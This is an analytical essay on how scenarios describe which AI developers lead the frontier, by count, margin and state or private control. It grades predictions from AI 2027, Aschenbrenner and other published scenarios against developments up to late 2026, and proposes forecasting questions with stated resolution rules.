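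Both routes have some support in published scenarios. The Government Office for Science thinks the United States could nationalise its leading companies some years after the Transformation Economy scenario. In its Take-Off scenario, the leading companies have already consolidated into a partnership with the government. Özcan and colleagues describe the choice between the two routes in one sentence of Arms Race. FrontierAI, which is ahead, asks to be the government's only partner, but the president brings in all three leading labs because he wants faster progress.

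On the merger route, two hostile state projects are equally capable for a year, which is when each side has most to fear from the other's next advance. The breakthrough route has no such period. A description of only the position in 2030 would leave out that the merger route came much closer to war.

The company with the breakthrough also has more opportunity to be careful, because it could use part of its ten-month lead to work on safety before the government steps in. The three level companies have no such lead, so their AI may reach the merged project with more problems that nobody had time to fix. The label for 2030 would not help an analyst find out whether a long lead had made AI safer.

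The merged project would also start with three sets of research methods, while the nationalised company would have only one. In Arms Race, the three labs' distinct ideas help to speed up the joint project. Singer and Garzino Demo illustrate the value of such differences with the decades-long disagreement over whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. After one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, most scientists stopped looking, but the few who carried on were right. A merged AI project could make the same mistake if its managers chose one approach early and closed the other teams, so having three sets of methods helps only if people can keep working on them separately.

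Nationalisation leaves two other companies in business. They are behind, but they have their own staff and chips, so they can check the government's claims and could catch up if the policy changed. After the merger, restoring competition would mean dividing up researchers, computers and perhaps copies of the same model. Investors would also be less willing to fund the new companies, since the government had taken over the last ones.

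People who wanted to avoid a single government project would have had to act before 2030, and at different times on the two routes. On the first, they could have tried to spread the breakthrough to other developers in 2028 or opposed the takeover in 2029. On the second, better security might have prevented the theft, and a legislature could have refused to pay for the merger.

### Writing down the steps

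An author can record such a path by listing the four components at each date, with the event that leads to the next date. A question mark shows that a value is unknown, so that readers don't mistake a gap for a zero. With a six-month cut-off for the frontier, the first route above becomes:

The split between unipolar and multipolar hides how large the leader's advantage is and whether the leader is private or state-controlled. In one scenario, three private developers are level in 2027, and a breakthrough then puts a single private developer 10 months ahead in 2028. Nationalisation puts the leading project under state control by 2029, when the size of its lead is unspecified. After further progress, the state project is 12 months ahead in 2030. This scenario would be labelled unipolar from 2028 onwards, despite the change in who controls the leading project.

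The order is always number, margin, outside control, inside control. For longer stories a table is easier to read. This is Arms Race, up to the ending called Multipolar World:

| Date | Number | Margin | Outside control | Inside control | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Three American labs, one Chinese company close behind | ? | Private companies; spy agencies get early access | ? | A cyber breakthrough leads to a joint American project |
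| Late 2026 | An American partnership and a Chinese consortium | America ahead by ? | Public-private in both countries | 200 people know of the American project | China steals model weights |
| June 2027 | The same two | Level | The same | ? | The American project reaches full capacity |
| Early 2028 | The same two | America ahead by ? | The same | ? | Cyberattacks, a blockade of Taiwan and a nuclear standoff |
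| 2029 | The same two, with Europe starting its own | ? | States, with foreign auditors | ? | |

The frontier is multipolar in both the first row and the last, so comparing only the labels would miss the change from private competition to state projects under foreign inspection.

The question marks are useful too. Özcan and colleagues say that an American cyberattack in February 2028 sets China back one month, but they never give the American lead in months. Without the size of the lead, readers can't tell how much this matters. The setback would be serious if China was two weeks behind and hoping to overtake, and minor if it was a year behind.

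An author who names the event also has to check what else it changes. A theft can close the gap in models without closing the gap in the ability to use them. China's consortium struggles to run the stolen models on its own chips and falls behind again within months, partly because it lacks practical know-how that wasn't in the files. A merger reduces the number of developers, but it almost always changes who holds control inside them as well, because at least one chief executive has to give up the job.

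A failed funding round can affect both the number of developers and the leader's margin. In A Bright Winter, also by Özcan and colleagues, FrontierAI uses five times as much compute as any public model and gets only a modest improvement. Investors lose faith, and several prominent start-ups can't raise money. Only companies with established customers and infrastructure are well placed to survive. This leaves fewer developers, but the leader may be no further ahead because its own progress has also slowed.

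Planners can watch for dated events. The Government Office for Science tells users of its scenarios to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they would need to measure. "Unipolar" is a poor answer, because once the world is unipolar there may be little planners can do. A bid to buy a struggling developer, or a government's request for exclusive access to a model, comes earlier and is easier to notice. Pavel and colleagues drew on a similar RAND method, assumption-based planning, in which planners list the assumptions behind a plan and the signposts that would show one of them failing.

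### The case for two labels

The simple split is easy to remember, and a minister with half an hour for the subject won't study a table with five columns. It also keeps the number of scenarios manageable. Four components with three values each make 81 combinations, and following them over three dates makes 81 × 81 × 81, or 531,441, possible paths.

Testing policies against extreme cases also reveals weak ones quickly. A plan to buy AI from whichever company offers the best terms fails if there is only one company. A plan to put an inspector in every frontier developer becomes expensive if there are fifty. Even an unlikely disaster can deserve preparation, which is why Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for impact. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable.

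Some policies work in both unipolar and multipolar scenarios but fail in between. Suppose a competition authority investigates any AI company with more than half of the market. If one company has 90%, the rule applies to it, and if twenty companies have 5% each, the rule is probably unnecessary. In Big AI, three companies share about 85%. If their shares are equal, each has about 28%, so the authority does nothing while they jointly force governments to back down. Testing the rule only against a monopoly and a crowded market would miss this failure.

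Morphological analysis, the British office's method of discarding inconsistent combinations, can make a fuller set manageable. Suppose the frontier includes every developer within six months of the leader. The number of developers at the frontier can be one, two to three, or at least four. The leader's margin over the second developer can be under two months, two to six months, or more than six. If there is only one developer at the frontier, the margin must be more than six months, and if there are several, it must be six months or less. Only five of the nine combinations of number and margin are possible. With three values each for outside and inside control, this leaves 45 of 81 combinations.

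That step removes only worlds that contradict the definitions. Further cuts depend on judgement. Dropping the worlds in which four or more developers are all state projects would leave 39. An author might find those worlds implausible, but the United States, China, the EU and India could each build a state project. Such a rule can easily remove a world that matters, as happened when CFG's rule about front-runners excluded most worlds with a clear Chinese lead. In each of the 39, every developer also has the same outside and inside control, so none includes a private American company that competes with a Chinese state project. Allowing such mixtures would increase the number of worlds again.

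Another way is to start from the present and write one short story for each important event. An author might begin every story with three American companies close together at the frontier and add a different event to each: a breakthrough, a theft, a merger, a failed funding round, a nationalisation and the loss of a chip supplier. A workshop can discuss these six stories in a day. Because the stories share a starting point, participants can see what each event changes.

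However, stories with only one event stay close to the present. A set of them would not have included the three-way balance at the end of Arms Race, which comes about only after a secret merger, a theft, several cyberattacks and a nuclear standoff. Sequences of two different events would make 30 stories, and sequences of three would make 120, so the author would have to choose again.

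## Have earlier scenarios been right about who would lead?

The dates given for some events in published scenarios have passed, so readers can compare those predictions and stories with what had happened by early December 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) states that its goal was "predictive accuracy". In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called his main claim about a government project "not normative, but descriptive". Özcan and colleagues wrote five stories to show where different assumptions lead, not to predict one outcome, so a mismatch with events counts less against their stories.

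None of the earlier scenarios said which company would lead. OpenBrain and FrontierAI are invented, and a footnote to *AI 2027* explains that DeepCent stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba or another Chinese developer. Not naming a leader was prudent, since some of the strongest Chinese models of 2026 came from Moonshot and Z.ai, which the footnote doesn't name. The authors were specific about how many leaders there would be, how far apart they would be and what governments would do.

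| Source | Claim | Date | Outcome by early December 2026 | Does the wording allow a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Other companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | Late 2025 | Top American companies 0–2 months apart | Yes: wrong |
| *AI 2027* | The best Chinese company is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Best open-weight models about four months behind on public tests | Yes: roughly right |
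| *AI 2027* | China starts to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it | Mostly: apparently wrong |
| *AI 2027* | The Pentagon significantly expands contracts with the leader | Late 2026 | Contracts with several companies, and a ban on one of the two leaders | Partly: "significantly" has no threshold |
| Aschenbrenner | Some form of US government AGI project | 2027–28 | None on the scale he describes | Not before the end of 2028 |
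| Aschenbrenner | Two or three leading players | As AGI gets closer | Three | No firm date: right so far |
| Aschenbrenner | Open models lag by a couple of years | None | About four months | No firm date: wrong so far |
| Özcan and colleagues, Big AI | Three American companies level, two close behind | Early 2026 | Three close together, Meta and SpaceX further back | Yes: mostly right |
| Özcan and colleagues, The Plateau | A European company almost matches the leaders | End of 2025 | No European developer near the frontier | Yes: wrong |
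| Özcan and colleagues, Arms Race | A secret American project joins three labs | Late 2026 | No public evidence | No: it is secret |
| Özcan and colleagues, Arms Race | Chinese companies form a consortium and stop publishing weights | Late 2026 | Chinese open-weight models still close to the frontier | Yes: apparently wrong |

### A closer race than AI 2027 imagined

AI Futures, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the actual lead among the top American companies was zero to two months, below even the low end of its original range. Public rankings support this estimate, since leads on the ECI have typically lasted only weeks.

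The grading doesn't name the leader or list the models behind the figure. One reader objected in the comments that different companies were ahead in different areas, so it no longer made sense to call any of them the leader. The reader also guessed that customers were getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff. Anthropic held back better models later in 2026, so the verdict is more certain for 2025 than for 2026.

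In the scenario, other companies seem to be catching up in late 2026 until OpenBrain pulls ahead again with a model ten times cheaper than its last one. No company has pulled ahead like this with a released model. On 19 November, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the ECI. A week later, in *AI #196*, he described the feedback on Google's new Gemini Neon as remarkably positive, so Google may be close too.

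OpenBrain's long lead in the scenario came partly from the assumption that its AI would help its research more than its competitors' AI helped theirs. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI speeds up its algorithmic progress by 50%, and the company gains on its competitors. In reality, the leading companies all use AI heavily in their research, and none has visibly pulled away as a result.

### The Chinese follower and the Pentagon

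*AI 2027* was more accurate about China's lag. The open-weight lag of about four months leaves out American companies' unreleased models, so a gap of six months looks about right.

AI 2027 may have been right partly by luck, because it assumed that China had about 12% of the world's AI compute, including smuggled chips. Epoch AI's figure is just over 5%, but it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. If the true share was still well below 12%, Chinese developers either got more out of each chip or copied more from the leaders than the scenario assumed.

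In the scenario, China's leadership begins nationalisation in mid-2026 by making AI companies share information immediately. The full merger takes about a year, so it isn't due until mid-2027. Nothing comparable has come to light, and Chinese developers still release competing models. A commenter on *How did Leo do* (2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, argued that Beijing was if anything hindering its companies by discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, because it cared more about building up Huawei than about reaching AGI soon.

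The Pentagon did hire AI companies. The Decoder reports that SpaceX and xAI entered a $100 million competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, and that OpenAI took part but worked only on the voice control. It also reports that xAI had $200 million in defence contracts. The work is still a small part of the leading developers' business. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* puts the government's share of revenue at 5% for OpenAI and 2% for Anthropic, compared with 92.5% for Lockheed Martin.

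But the Pentagon could order Anthropic's models removed from its systems because OpenAI and others had models about as good, whereas the scenario has only one obvious contractor. If Anthropic had been six months ahead of everyone, as OpenBrain might have been, the ban would have meant giving up the best AI available. The scenario's error about the leader's margin therefore probably led it to misjudge how the government would treat the leader.

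### When is Aschenbrenner's project due?

Aschenbrenner writes that some form of government AGI project, which he calls The Project, will exist "by 27/28", and later that it will be under way "by late 26/27/28". On the most generous reading, the deadline is the end of 2028, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found in May that the political steps Aschenbrenner expected on the way to a government AI project had not happened. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to set up the project. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines have not yet passed.

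It may be hard to agree even in 2028 on whether the prediction came true, because a very small effort could count as "some form of" project. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Department of Energy to link up supercomputers and national laboratories, and *Intro to Skynet* (Houk) says the mission was described as a "Manhattan Project" for AI. A lenient judge could say that the prediction came true a year early. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported another possible step in June 2026, which the same judge might also accept if it happened.

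Aschenbrenner's fuller description, in which labs merge and a core team works at a secure site, is a better test. The Genesis Mission doesn't meet it, since the leading developers still choose their own managers and run their own research. A minority shareholding wouldn't meet it either. The prediction would clearly be right if the core teams of two leading labs were working under a government chain of command by the end of 2028.

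He also expected open models to fall about two years behind the frontier as companies kept their methods secret. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marks a similar claim, that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable advantage, as wrong. It puts two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, about three to six months behind. In a comment under *How did Leo do*, the creator of a live scorecard had also judged the claim wrong, but then wondered whether "right mechanism, wrong conclusion" would be fairer.

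Another commenter argued that China has no frontier labs, only labs that distil other companies' models by training on those models' answers. If so, Chinese developers could stay a few months behind the leaders indefinitely but could never overtake them by this method, and they would fall further behind if the leaders stopped selling access. A third commenter thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, even after allowing for distillation.

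### Five stories for one pair of years

Four of the five stories by Özcan and colleagues have three leading American companies or labs in 2025 or 2026. Because nearly every story shares this assumption, it is close to a prediction, and it has held up.

The stories differ on most other points, so one of them is likely to be right whatever happens. Europe's best developer almost matches the leaders by the end of 2025 in The Plateau, is about nine months behind by mid-2026 in Arms Race, and is 12 to 18 months behind in Big AI. Picking the best match afterwards favours authors who write many stories. A fairer test is whether a single story contains the whole combination of outcomes that occurred.

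Take-off comes closest to being right about who would lead. In that scenario, three American companies have widely used agents by the end of 2025, and several Chinese open-source developers are a few months behind them. By mid-2026 the Chinese company UnboundAI trails only the three American companies and is still publishing its models. But the scenario also has US officials on company boards by early 2027, and no leading developer is known to have accepted government officials on its board.

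The Diplomacy story is more accurate about early government access. Around New Year 2027 in the story, FrontierAI voluntarily lets a federal testing centre examine its newest model before release. The real government's voluntary system began about six months earlier, in June 2026. But the parts of the five stories set in 2025 and 2026 include nothing like the forced shutdown of two Anthropic models that same June.

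### Errors about pace and errors about who leads

AI Futures found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they don't want to dominate the result. Individual grades can also change for reasons unrelated to recent progress. One author explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade for AI's effect on research speed was low mostly because the authors had changed their minds about how large the effect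 had originally been.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Slowing the timeline this way can correct an error about pace, but it makes the error about the lead worse. If every company takes about 1.5 times as long to reach each milestone, a gap of three to nine months becomes about five to fourteen months, while the actual gap was two months at most.

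A scenario can also get the pace of AI progress right but the politics wrong, or the reverse. Dubach found that most of Aschenbrenner's technology and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on track, even though governments had mostly not acted as he expected. The Plateau is right that no government project had taken over AI by late 2026, but it has progress levelling off, whereas frontier capability actually kept rising quickly.

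The two kinds of error aren't completely separate, because someone has to choose which real company to compare with OpenBrain. AI Futures used OpenAI's revenue and valuation, which was a natural choice for 2025, but by late 2026 Anthropic had an equal claim to the lead.

### How to grade a story

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, describes a tradeoff between detail and plausibility. He and his coauthors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, knowing that a vaguer one would be more likely to be true. If a story has ten independent details that are each 80% likely, eight will come true on average, but the chance that all ten do is only 11%. A few wrong details are therefore weak evidence that the author forecast badly, especially if the story came without probabilities.

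Success so far is also weak evidence about later years. *AI 2027* describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends. It cites Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as surprisingly successful. But the successful predictions it lists, such as chip export controls and $100 million training runs, are about technology and policy, not about which company would be ahead or by how much.

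The graders had discretion too. AI Futures graded its own work, and *How did Leo do* used Anthropic's Claude for the substantive analysis. People also mostly grade famous scenarios, which may have become famous because they had started to look right. A dull 2024 scenario in which three companies stayed level for years might have been more accurate, but few people would remember it.

### Questions with a stated answer

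Forecasting questions avoid some of these problems because they have a date and a resolution rule set in advance. Many questions about AI concern only the pace of progress, so a score of 81% on a coding test counts the same whichever company achieves it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses benchmark forecasts that turned out too high, and notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 made more aggressive forecasts.

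Questions about who leads need more careful rules. Here are some possible ones, with the answers that late 2026 would have given:

| Question | Rule | Answer in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which company has the top-ranked model? | Highest ECI score among released models | A tie between OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Which company has the top-ranked model? | Highest score on the Artificial Analysis index | Anthropic |
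| Is China more than six months behind? | Gap in index points, divided by the average yearly pace | Yes, about seven months |
| Is China more than six months behind? | Time since an American model first reached the same score | No, about four months |
| Does the US government run a frontier project? | The core researchers of a leading developer work under government command | No |

The answers about China assume that the best open-weight model is Chinese. In both pairs, two forecasters with the same view of the world could give opposite answers because they had read different rules. A question about the top-ranked model also needs a rule for ties.

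Past changes of leader give a rough starting probability. If the median lead on the ECI stays at about seven weeks and the risk of losing first place is constant, a model that takes first place has about a 28% chance of still holding it after three months. Its developer has a higher chance of being first then, because it may release a better model or retake the lead. Today's ranking hardly matters for a date a year away, and a forecaster might start by giving Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about a third each. No such record exists for the question about a government project.

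Probabilities also make it possible to penalise overconfidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to a lead of at least three months in late 2025 would score 0.81, and one who gave 40% would score 0.16. *AI 2027* gives a range of three to nine months but no probability, so it can't be scored this way.

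A forecasting question about the top-ranked model resolves the same way whether the lead is half a point or a year. It also doesn't cover unreleased models or who can overrule the company. Forecasters could cover more of this with conditional questions, such as whether the US government will take control of a developer within a year if that developer gets six months ahead. But such a question can be resolved only if a developer gets that far ahead, and in 2026 none visibly did.
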